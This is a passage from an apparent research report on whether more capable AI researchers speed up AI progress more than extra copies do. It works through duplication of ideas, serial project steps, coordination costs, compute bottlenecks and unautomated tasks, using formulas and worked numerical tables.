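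Research ideas show a similar pattern. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) had an AI agent generate 4,000 ideas and found only 200 that were not near-duplicates. The number of new ideas levelled off as the agent continued, as it would in the search model with a small M. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) generated 219,655 ideas across 12 scientific fields, using five language models and five ways of organising the agents. Its measure of breadth, the average distance in meaning between two ideas in the same research area, was 7.5 percent lower for the AI ideas than for human papers, even though the agents were told to produce novel ideas.

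It is less clear whether more capable systems overlap more. When Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment with the newer GPT-5.6, its sessions were more alike than GPT-4o's. The first ideas from ten people covered about 14 of the 28 categories, compared with about 9 for ten GPT-4o sessions and about 4 for ten GPT-5.6 sessions. Ten identical ideas would have covered 3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if both are accurate overall or if they come from the same developer.

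But *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models produced more varied product ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. In Tang and Yang's study, GPT-5.4 had the lowest breadth of the five models, but breadth rose with size among the four smaller ones. An upgrade may therefore widen or narrow the range of ideas, and a developer cannot tell which from how well a single copy performs.

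Researchers also dispute the size of the problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 language models on open-ended questions and found that even different models often gave very similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that any set of answers to the same question would show much of this similarity, although some remains after they allow for that. Deng and colleagues found that measures based on distance in meaning, like the one Tang and Yang use, exaggerate the gap between people and models because a model words its ideas more uniformly. The gap was two to three times as large on such measures as when they counted categories.

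Some evidence already supports the second half of Trammell's argument. Deng and colleagues gave each session of GPT-4o the persona of a different, randomly chosen person, such as a retired politician or an ink chemist. The sessions covered 208 combinations, the same number as the human group. Variety exceeded the human level when the researchers also told the model to draft short titles and revise them to be more different before writing out the ideas. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that training a small model for scientific originality raised its coverage of different types of research from 0.74 to 0.94, where 1 is full coverage.

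Another way to reduce duplication is to mix different models. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that a community of different models would search more widely than any one model, with much smaller drawbacks than variety has in human teams. Terwiesch and colleagues got more varied product ideas by pooling models from several companies. The benefit looks smaller for research ideas. In Tang and Yang's data, the average distance between ideas was 0.554 for AI ideas in general, 0.570 for ideas from different models, and 0.599 for human papers, so mixing models closed only about a third of the gap between AI and human ideas.

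These remedies have mostly increased the variety of proposals, which is useful only if enough of the proposals are good. A persona can easily change which fitness products a model suggests, but it may not help the model notice a promising experiment it would otherwise have missed. In *TIDE* (2026), telling parallel agents to look for less obvious problems helped in one setting and hurt in another. Agents also need to know what the others are doing. In an example from *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), two agents with shared notes still built the same two features twice within 13 minutes.

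Assigning each copy a different part of the search is a direct way to reduce duplication. Nakajima proves that the benefit of having a coordinator spread searchers out grows steadily with the chance that their clues come from a common source. Copies of one AI system should therefore gain more from a good division of labour than people with independent judgement would. But a coordinator can only assign ideas that somebody has thought of. If every copy overlooks the same 60 ideas out of 100, dividing up the other 40 more efficiently will not uncover the missing ones. To find those, the developer needs a different system or one that considers a wider range of ideas.

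## Sequential steps and coordination: where one better researcher can outdo many

Even if a coordinator eliminated all duplicated work, 1,000 researchers would not finish a project 1,000 times as fast as one, because they would still have to coordinate and do some steps in order. A researcher who thinks faster finishes each of those steps sooner, and a more capable one may need fewer of them.

### A small project graph

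Suppose a laboratory wants to test a new method for training AI models, and only one person can work on a step at a time.

| Step | Days at ordinary speed | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Design the method | 4 | – |
| Write the training code | 6 | Design |
| Prepare the data | 5 | Design |
| Build the evaluation | 5 | Design |
| Run the experiment (computer time) | 4 | Code, data and evaluation |
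| Interpret the results | 4 | Experiment |

One researcher takes 28 days to finish the project. Two take 22, because one can write the code while the other prepares the data and then builds the evaluation. Three take 18. A fourth would have nothing to do, since the code, the data and the evaluation each already have someone working on them, so a thousand researchers would also take 18 days. The longest chain of steps (design, code, experiment, interpretation) takes 18 days, and this length is the project's serial depth.

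Doubling how fast researchers think shortens every step except the experiment. One researcher at double speed finishes in 16 days, sooner than any number of ordinary researchers could, and three such researchers finish in 11 days.

A more capable researcher can remove steps from the graph. Suppose the original design has two flaws that show up only in experimental results, and the second stays hidden until someone fixes the first. An ordinary team has to go through the whole project three times, which takes at least 54 days however many people it has. A researcher who notices both flaws at the design stage goes through it once, and can finish alone in 28 days at ordinary speed. She also runs one experiment instead of three, which cuts the time spent waiting for computers from 12 days to four. Ordinary researchers would still wait 12 days even if they thought infinitely fast.

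Extra people substitute better for foresight when the laboratory can list the alternatives at the start. If each design has an independent one-in-three chance of working, three ordinary teams with a design each have a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeds. A single better team whose design has a two-in-three chance does slightly worse, at 67 percent. Capability matters much more when researchers must learn from one failure before they know what to try next.

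Computer scientists have a formula for the simplest version of this limit. Amdahl's law, from 1967, applies to a job in which a share s has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly. N workers then speed it up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a tenth of a job is sequential, no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast as one worker could. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on problems that resist parallel computation, calls this a hard upper bound on what parallel work can achieve.

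Such a bound doesn't fit a constant λ. If a tenth of the job is sequential, going from one worker to two raises the speed by 82 percent, which is equivalent to λ = 0.86. Going from 10 to 20 is equivalent to λ = 0.39, and going from 100 to 200 to only 0.06. Someone who measured λ on small teams would greatly overestimate what a very large team could do.

But a laboratory with 1,000 researchers wouldn't put them all on one project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, notes computer scientist John Gustafson's 1988 reply to Amdahl that extra capacity can go into larger problems instead of finishing the same one sooner. The laboratory could run over 300 projects at once, with three people on each. Output would then rise almost in proportion to staff as long as the projects were independent. The limit returns when one project needs another's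 results, as often happens in a field where new methods build on earlier ones.

### The cost of working together

Dividing a project also creates work that a lone researcher doesn't have. Someone has to explain the design to the person writing the code, and someone has to find out why the code and the data don't fit. If everyone in a group needs to keep in touch with everyone else, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size, from 45 among 10 people to 4,950 among 100. *The Novelty Bottleneck* traces this point to the software engineer Fred Brooks, who made it in 1975.

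As a rough illustration, suppose each researcher spends 1 percent of her time coordinating with each colleague. Ten researchers then do the work of 9.1 who don't have to coordinate, and 50 do the work of 25.5. A hundred do the work of only one, because each spends 99 percent of her time on coordination. Real organisations avoid this by forming separate teams and sending information through managers, so the calculation exaggerates the lost time in large groups. Under these assumptions, though, no number of ordinary researchers can match one person who works alone and is 26 times as productive as an ordinary researcher.

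Whether an improvement in quality avoids the coordination penalty depends on how much the better researchers have to tell each other. If the ten researchers each become twice as productive and their meetings take no longer, output doubles from 9.1 to 18.2. If they have twice as many results to explain and explain them no faster, output rises to 16.4, barely more than the 16.2 the laboratory would get by doubling its staff. They would keep the full benefit if they also read and wrote twice as fast.

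A more capable researcher may also take on a larger part of the problem. Suppose a system has 12 parts that all affect one another. If each researcher can keep three parts in mind, the laboratory needs four people and has six pairs to coordinate. If each can keep six in mind, it needs two people and has one pair. A researcher who understands all 12 doesn't need to coordinate with anyone, and can see how changing one part affects the rest. She may still be slower than a team if the parts involve a lot of routine work.

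Copies of an AI system could coordinate much more easily than people. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same weights and background information, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. The same weights also give them the same blind spots, so easier coordination may come with more duplication. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, suggest that copies might exchange their internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works, instead of putting everything into words. They guess that better coordination could be worth a factor of three to ten. Better coordination makes extra copies more useful, which raises λ and reduces the advantage of better researchers.

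### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

Davidson and Houlden separate the number of AI copies from their thinking speed in a short calculation. They imagine an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company can then do 900 times as much thinking as before, but has the same computing power for experiments.

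They give thinking a weight of α = 0.5, the labour share, with experiments making up the other half. They set λ at 0.6 and apply it only to the number of copies. If N is the increase in copies and s the increase in speed, software progress speeds up by a factor of

N^(αλ) × s^α

The copies contribute a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the speed contributes a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they make software progress about 15 times as fast. Treating speed and the number of copies in another way would change the result considerably.

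| What the penalty applies to | Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Copies and speed | 900^0.3 | 7.7 |
| Copies only (Davidson and Houlden) | 30^0.3 × 30^0.5 | 15 |
| Neither | 900^0.5 | 30 |

A developer might have to choose between running 900 copies at human speed and one copy at 900 times human speed. The total amount of thinking is the same, but in Davidson and Houlden's formula the 900 copies give a speed-up of 7.7 and the single fast copy gives 30. A harsher penalty for adding copies widens the gap. At λ = 0.4, the 900 copies would give only 3.9, and the fast copy would still give 30.

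Exempting speed from the penalty makes sense if the penalty comes from sequential steps. Davidson and Houlden explain λ with the old joke that nine women can't make a baby in a month, and faster thinking shortens the time a sequence of thinking steps takes. The case is weaker if the penalty comes from duplication, since faster copies also repeat more of each other's work. If duplication lowered the exponent on speed from 0.5 to 0.4, halfway back to the penalised value, the total speed-up would be a factor of 11.

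Besides the calculation, Davidson and Houlden draw on surveys of AI researchers and on other forecasts, which mostly give between 5 and 28, and settle on a median of 8 with a range from 2 to 32. This median is close to the 7.7 in the table, but they chose it to be conservative, not because they think speed should face the penalty. They also say they know of no good evidence for the value of λ.

The calculation assumes that the AI systems are as capable as the people they replace, so it doesn't show whether the penalty applies to capability. Suppose the systems also did 30 times as much research as a person in the same thinking time. Progress would be another 5.5 times as fast if capability acted like speed, but only another 2.8 times as fast if it acted like extra copies. Elsewhere in their model, Davidson and Houlden convert capability gains into an equivalent number of parallel copies,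 so the penalty applies to those gains by definition.

Davidson and Houlden expect capability to have a large effect. They write that an AI system that matched the best human researcher would be worth far more than 30 average ones. They cite two estimates from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecasting scenario: a 5-fold speed-up from AI systems that match the best human coders, and a 417-fold speed-up from systems that match the best human researchers. They treat the two workforces as roughly equal in number and speed, so most of the difference comes from capability. With their exponent of 0.3 on copies, raising the speed-up from 5-fold to 417-fold by adding coders alone would take about 2.5 million times as many. Both estimates are forecasters' judgements, made without observing such systems at work.

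### One researcher against a thousand

With so little evidence on λ, forecasters have tried to test it against intuition. If faster thinking escapes the penalty, 1,000 researchers make as much progress as one researcher of the same ability who thinks 1,000^λ times as fast. That is about 63 times as fast if λ is 0.6, 16 times if it is 0.4, and 4 times if it is 0.2.

Forecasters have proposed both of the lower values. In an online debate, one participant preferred λ = 0.4, and another objected that the comparison it implies is very hard to believe. The equation compares researchers of equal ability, so an average researcher at a leading AI company, sped up 16 times, would have to compete with the whole company. The objector thought this just about conceivable, but only for the company's best researcher. At λ = 0.2, an average researcher sped up four times would keep up with 1,000 colleagues,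 which the objector found even harder to believe.

The same objector considered λ = 0.4 reasonable for smaller changes. That value implies that 1,000 researchers are as good as 100 who think 2.5 times as fast, which is much easier to believe. The two judgements are compatible if λ falls as a workforce grows. This could happen because the first few researchers on a subject can work on different things, while the last 900 may have to share problems that others have taken up. The objector's central estimate of λ was about 0.55 for the changes that AI companies are likely to face.

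Amdahl's law shows how one better researcher could outdo many in some cases. If a tenth of a project is sequential, 1,000 people finish it 9.9 times as fast as one person. A single researcher who thinks ten times as fast would finish sooner, provided that every step consists of thinking. The 9.9-fold speedup from 1,000 people is equivalent to an average λ of 0.33. A low λ is therefore believable for one tightly connected project, but much less believable for a company that can run many projects at once.

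The two sides may also have meant different things by λ, which could explain much of their disagreement. The person defending the low value appeared to include limits on computing power, so that value would correspond to αλ in Davidson and Houlden's formula. If αλ is 0.4 and α is 0.5, then λ is 0.8, and the lone researcher would have to think 251 times as fast. If αλ is 0.2, then λ is 0.4 and the factor is 16 again.

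The test concerns speed, and a similar test for capability leads to a stronger objection. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that in the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. A lower λ raises the number of students needed, but enough of them would still outdo him. If Radford does 100 times as much alone as a student and the penalty doesn't apply to capability, matching him takes about 2,150 students at λ = 0.6 and 100,000 at λ = 0.4.

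Tadepalli instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does on them per unit of computing power. More copies then can't make up for a task that none of them can do. But the model still applies λ to the combined output of all tasks, so the penalty still applies to capability. The contest between Radford and the students also depends partly on sequence. If each important result depends on recognising why the last experiment failed, a class of any size that misreads the first result will spend its effort on the wrong second experiment.

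### Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell argues against a constant λ in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026). He gives the example of doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do so in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Chan and colleagues similarly note that the equation implies infinite labour would produce infinite progress in finite time, which can't happen if researchers have to solve some problems in sequence.

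Researchers have to choose what to try, and good choices depend on earlier results. A company could not avoid this by buying enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. With present technology, storing them all would take equipment far wider than the distance light has travelled since the Big Bang.

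Trammell adds an input he calls parallelization technology, which is whatever lets researchers divide work, do it side by side, coordinate it and combine the results. One example would be an accurate simulator of the factory, since engineers could test many changes at once. Another is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. Effective research then equals whichever is scarcer, the raw research input or the technology for using it in parallel. He thinks the raw input has usually been scarcer, but that this could change if automation makes the number of researchers grow extremely fast.

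He distinguishes three cases for research that AI has fully automated:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, it never holds progress back, and the usual condition for an explosion applies.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising.

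A simple version of the idea, written here in the report's own notation, replaces L in the idea equation with the smaller of two numbers:

dA/dt = δ [min(L, P)]^λ A^(1−β)

P is the number of researchers that current tools can use productively. Below P, extra researchers face the usual penalty, and above it they add nothing. With fixed computing power and full automation, L rises in proportion to A. Let P rise in proportion to A^φ, so that φ measures how quickly better technology raises the ceiling. Once P is the smaller number, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λφ−β), and progress accelerates only if

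φ > β/λ

Since r = λ/β, this means φ must exceed 1/r. The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so r is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.67.

| φ | Result once AI research is fully automated | Time for each doubling of A, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | The usual explosion | 13 percent less |
| 0.8 | A slower explosion | 5 percent less |
| 0.67 | Steady exponential growth | The same |
| 0.5 | Slowing growth | 7 percent more |

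Historical estimates of r are therefore only partly useful in Trammell's model. If r is below 1, progress doesn't explode, whatever happens to the ceiling. If r is above 1, whether it explodes depends on a quantity that he says researchers have barely studied. He expects automation to raise the ceiling once, by a large amount, because AI systems are much easier to coordinate than people. After that, a growing population of copies could reach the new ceiling too.

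### Whether better researchers raise the ceiling

Trammell's ceiling applies to the amount of research effort that can proceed in parallel. He separately lists the rising intelligence of each AI system as another way automation could speed up research, along with the possibility that AI researchers, unlike people, won't leave to start rival companies. His summary doesn't include intelligence in the rule about the scarcer input, and there are several ways to include it.

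If a developer has 10,000 copies of an AI system but its tools can use only 1,000 of them, running another 10,000 copies would achieve nothing. Making every copy twice as capable would also achieve nothing if the limit is on total research effort, because each copy would use twice as much of the available capacity. If the limit is instead on the number of researchers, 1,000 better copies could work where 1,000 ordinary ones did, and progress would be twice as fast (with θ = 1). If the upgrade also raised that limit by half, to 1,500 copies, progress would be about 2.6 times as fast at λ = 0.6.

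Which version fits depends on what creates the ceiling. A laboratory might have a single process for checking changes and merging them into a shared system. Researchers who produced twice as many changes would only lengthen the queue, just as doubling the number of researchers would. But if they produced the same number of changes and each was better, the process could handle them all. Better researchers might also redesign the process. Trammell notes that raising the ceiling is itself a research problem. Greater research ability could therefore help there too, though he adds that this work faces the same constraints as any other.

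When progress is limited because experiments must run one after another, more capable researchers help by needing fewer rounds or getting more out of each. Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI developers could bring the time for one round of self-improvement arbitrarily close to zero. In his analysis, the rounds get shorter during an intelligence explosion until they approach a minimum length. If each round improves AI by the same factor, growth then becomes exponential, at a very fast but steady rate.

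Suppose the shortest possible round takes a month and doubles the level of technology. That gives 12 doublings a year, and extra copies of the same researchers can't raise that number if the existing copies already fill every parallel branch. Researchers good enough to quadruple the level each round would achieve 24 doublings a year without shortening the round. Because of fishing-out, they would have to keep improving to sustain that rate.

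## Limits that also hold back better researchers: experiments and unautomated tasks

Even in a laboratory where nobody repeats or waits for anyone else's work, researchers who are twice as good may not make discoveries twice as fast. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and being better researchers doesn't give them more of it. Some tasks may also still depend on people, and better AI doesn't speed those up. Making researchers more capable could therefore have diminishing returns even if it avoids the parallelization penalty.

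### Thinking and experiments as separate inputs

Economists often represent the need for experiments with a production function that has two inputs:

R = L^α C^(1−α)

R is research input, which replaces L in the idea equation. L is now the total amount of thinking, or the number of researchers multiplied by how good each one is. C is the computing power available for experiments, and α is the labour share from Davidson and Houlden's calculation. With α = 0.5 and C fixed, making the researchers twice as good multiplies research input by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, whatever the value of λ. Doubling research input through quality alone would require researchers who are four times as good.

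Modellers disagree about where to apply the penalty, λ, when R goes into the idea equation. Whitfill and Wu apply it to all of R, as does *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, so at λ = 0.6 the gain of 1.41 shrinks to 1.23. Davidson and Houlden's formula applies λ only to the number of copies, so better researchers keep the full 1.41.

The gain from better researchers also depends on the value of α. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests 0.7, because wages make up about 70 percent of research spending across the US economy. Doubling researchers' quality would then raise research input by a factor of 1.62. AI companies spend relatively more on computers, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries account for only about a third of the cost of training models. If α is also a third, the factor is 1.26.

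### When experiments set a ceiling

In this formula, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. Researchers 10,000 times as good would raise research input a hundredfold with the same computers. But thinking and experiments may be poor substitutes for each other, in which case research input has an upper limit.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ percent more compute per researcher. Above 1, the two inputs replace each other easily. Below 1, each is of little use without the other, and at 0 the laboratory needs them in fixed proportions. The general formula is

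R = [α L^ρ + (1 − α) C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The earlier formula is the special case σ = 1. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as thinking becomes abundant, leaving only the experiments term. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this formula with α = 0.5 to calculate the ceilings in the last column of the table. The other columns follow from the same formula.

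| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research input if researchers are twice as good | If 100 times as good | If infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 1.37 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | No ceiling |

The first doubling of quality gives almost the same result in every row, so a developer could not tell from one modest upgrade how close the ceiling was. The ceiling is the same whether the extra thinking comes from more researchers or better ones, and whether or not λ applies to capability. If λ doesn't apply, a laboratory needs a smaller improvement to approach the ceiling.

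According to Forethought, estimates of σ from the wider economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. It considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research and is doubtful about one below 30, partly because the estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thinking many thousands of times. The estimates also compare workplaces by how many workers they have, not by how able those workers are.

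### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could see how far the companies shifted from people to computers.

Their first specification treats raw computing power as the input. Compute per employee rose more than in proportion to the change in relative prices, and σ was estimated at 2.58. On this estimate, thinking is a good substitute for compute, and a shortage of compute would not stop an intelligence explosion.

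The second specification measures the input as the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Those runs have grown so much that each experiment has become more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

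Whitfill and Wu also work out when AI systems that can replace human researchers would set off an explosion with a fixed amount of computing power:

- If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β.
- If σ equals 1, αλ must be greater than β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that proportional improvements get easier to find as technology advances. They find this fairly implausible.

With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and α = 0.5, for example, the explosion happens only in the first case. If researchers' quality rises in proportion to software efficiency and λ doesn't apply to quality, the second condition becomes α > β, which these values meet, but the third doesn't change. So whether the penalty applies to capability can decide the outcome when σ is 1, but makes no difference when σ is lower.

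The evidence doesn't settle which specification is right. If raw compute were the correct input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left the estimate alone, and instead it fell from 2.58 to about zero. But the second specification relies on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent. (The two estimates may define research compute differently.)

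The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu use another method, σ drops to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but this estimate is below 1, although the gap is small enough that it could be statistical error. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls these findings inconclusive. In a research note, METR (2026) reviews several possible bottlenecks, including experiments and data, and does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

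Both specifications also treat all employees as equally able, although better ones might use the same compute differently.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Experiments are one example of work that better thinking may not speed up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) treats the problem more generally, dividing research into many tasks, some for machines and some for people. In his analysis, how much progress a fixed budget can buy depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

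He borrows the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who used it to ask how much being smarter helps with a given task and what other factors start to limit progress. In the model, these returns are the percentage by which progress speeds up when machines become 1 percent more productive at the tasks they already do. For small improvements, this percentage equals machines' share of research spending. If machines account for a third of spending, a 1 percent improvement speeds up progress by about 0.33 percent. When there are bottlenecks, the return falls as the machines get better.

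For larger improvements, let s be machines' initial share of spending and m the factor by which their productivity rises. With σ = 0.5 between tasks, which Benjamin Jones considers typical of research, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 − s + s/√m)^(−2)

With s = 1/3, machines that are ten times as productive speed up progress by a factor of 1.7, and machines that are 100 times as productive by a factor of 2.0. Even infinitely productive machines give only (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. Two factors of 1.5 multiply to give this limit. One comes from removing the delay that the machines' tasks caused, and the other from spending on people the third of the budget that used to pay for machines. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, and instruments such as microscopes do the others, the limit falls to 1.44.

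Taking over more tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely productive machines also take over a quarter of the tasks people now do, progress becomes four times as fast. If they take over 90 percent, it becomes 225 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to do about half of the tasks people now do, however good it is at the tasks it does.

Benjamin Jones supports his choice of σ with earlier research on how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of fields, and with the history of computing. A computer can do a regression in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but progress in economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. He expects the limits to vary by field, though. Extreme intelligence could speed up progress enormously in fields where nearly all of the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design. AI research is partly software design and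 partly experiment, so the limits there could be weak or strong.

Tadepalli applies a similar model to AI research, with σ = 0.61. When AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited computing power for running AI researchers could raise research capacity to at most 5.9 times that of the human staff alone. At 90 percent of tasks, the limit is about 370 times. More capable AI can do more tasks, which raises the limit but also divides the same computing power among more tasks, so a developer needs efficiency gains too. On Tadepalli's central estimates, capability is growing more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, and efficiency is growing only just fast enough.

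In both models, making AI better at a task it already performs has the same effect as adding copies, so Tadepalli counts it as a gain in efficiency. In these models, a capability upgrade also lets AI perform new tasks, which adding copies does not. Neither model covers the full effect of research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Tadepalli leaves out both experimental compute and research taste beyond the best human level.

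Limits of this kind can also come from the technology. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that contains two necessary processes, only one of which AI researchers know how to improve. If the two use equal amounts of compute, reducing one's compute use to zero makes the system only twice as efficient. AI-driven progress could then be rapid at first and stall until AI became good enough to improve the other process.

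### Better researchers may need fewer experiments

A researcher with better taste gets more out of each unit of computing power, which the two-input formula leaves out because it assumes that quality affects only thinking. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 full training runs a month, and one in 20 of its ideas works, so it finds five improvements. If better researchers choose ideas that work one time in ten, the same computers yield ten improvements. If they can also recognise a failing run halfway through and stop it, the computers have time for about 180 runs, which yield about 18 improvements. Ten times as many ordinary researchers would still find five, because they would have the same computers and choose ideas no better than before.

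Ordinary researchers could use their extra time to check designs more carefully, which is how labour substitutes for compute in Whitfill and Wu's account. This helps as long as more checking catches more mistakes. With copies of one AI system, extra checking is likely to stop helping early, because the copies tend to miss the same mistakes.

To include taste, let capability rise by a factor of q and let each unit of compute become q^τ times as productive. With σ = 1, research input then rises by a factor of

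q^(α + τ(1−α))

At α = 0.5, doubling capability multiplies research input by 1.41 if it saves no compute (τ = 0), by 1.68 if τ is 0.5, and by 2 if τ is 1. When τ is 1, the shortage of compute no longer reduces the return to quality, whatever the value of σ, because doubling both inputs always doubles research input in these formulas. The disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates would then matter much less. If τ and σ are both below 1, the experiments term eventually dominates, and research input grows only in proportion to q^τ.

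Whitfill and Wu's second specification already includes a term for this effect. They multiply the number of near-frontier experiments by x, the benefit of learning from smaller ones. If researchers can predict a full-scale result from a run a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000, because the compute for one full-scale experiment is enough for 1,000 informative smaller ones. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant, which assumes that AI systems are no better at such predictions than people. If x rose with capability, researchers could run more useful experiments on the same computers.

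Forethought makes the same argument less formally. It expects very capable AI researchers to design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop them early, and it notes that a washing-machine factory has no real equivalent. With more efficient algorithms, experiments at a given level of capability also need less compute, although adding copies would bring this benefit too. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If quality improved only thinking, with α = 0.5 and no penalty, the best researcher would have to be 36 times as good as the median one to produce that speedup. The respondents may have assumed that better researchers also waste less compute, but the survey collected only eight people's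 guesses.

### Experiments that cannot shrink

Small experiments are useful only if their results hold at full size. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports research by his team suggesting that they often don't for the most important discoveries. He says the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations whose benefit grows with scale. Tadepalli cites an analysis of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, in which such innovations account for a factor of 2,700 and everything else for 2.6.

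A small test of such an innovation may show almost no benefit. Better researchers might still notice a trend across several small sizes, or understand why the method should improve with scale. But they may eventually need a large run to find out whether they are right.

Suppose a fifth of a laboratory's experimental compute goes to large runs that nobody can shrink or avoid, and researchers who are ten times as good need only a tenth of the compute for all other experiments. Each project then needs 28 percent of the compute it used to, so the same computers support 3.6 times as many projects. With α = 0.5 and σ = 1, research input rises by a factor of 6.0, compared with 3.2 if better researchers saved no compute and 10 if they could shrink every experiment. The same computers can never support more than five times as many projects, however good the researchers become.

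Better researchers may be able to avoid some large runs even if they cannot make them smaller, which would make this limit less strict. If only one in five large runs confirms an improvement, researchers with perfect foresight would need a fifth as many. Better researchers might also test several improvements in one run, though they might not learn which ones worked. Better ideas can also raise the value of each run when the number of runs is fixed, because a large run uses the same amount of compute whether the idea it tests saves 1 percent of training compute or 50 percent.

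Forethought also points out that over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen. If such experiments were a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Forethought argues that it did not. This is evidence against the view that research must combine thinking and large experiments in fixed proportions. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the number of researchers was also growing and some of the gains came from larger scale.

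### A discount on quality with a different cause

If doubling the capability of a developer's AI researchers speeds up progress by only 23 percent, the cause could be either the parallelization penalty or unautomated tasks. Applying the full penalty to quality gives this figure when α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6. Benjamin Jones's formula also gives 23 percent when machines with a third of the budget become twice as productive, and his model has no parallelization penalty, since doubling the budget doubles the pace. The developer would gain from reducing duplicated work if the penalty were the cause, but would have to automate more tasks if unautomated tasks were holding back progress.

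The discounts on quality and on numbers can therefore differ in size even when both exist. The table compares them for a fixed amount of experimental compute, with α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and σ = 1. Doubling the number of copies speeds up progress by a factor of 1.23 in every row.

| How capability acts | Speed-up from doubling capability | Increase in copies with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full penalty, no saving on experiments | 1.23 | 2 times |
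| No penalty, no saving on experiments | 1.41 | 3.2 times |
| No penalty, some saving (τ = 0.5) | 1.68 | 5.7 times |
| No penalty, full saving (τ = 1) | 2 | 10 times |

In the second row, the shortage of compute lowers the exponent on capability to 0.5 and the exponent on copies from 0.6 to 0.3. Capability is therefore still penalized less than copies, even though its exponent is below the original λ of 0.6. The upgrade is still worth 3.2 times as many copies, the same as if experiments were unlimited. A fair test of whether capability escapes the penalty therefore has to compare better researchers with more researchers on the same computers. If σ is below 1 and experiments are already close to limiting progress, adding copies will achieve almost nothing, and an upgrade will help mainly by getting more out of each experiment.

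## What the measured penalty in human research includes

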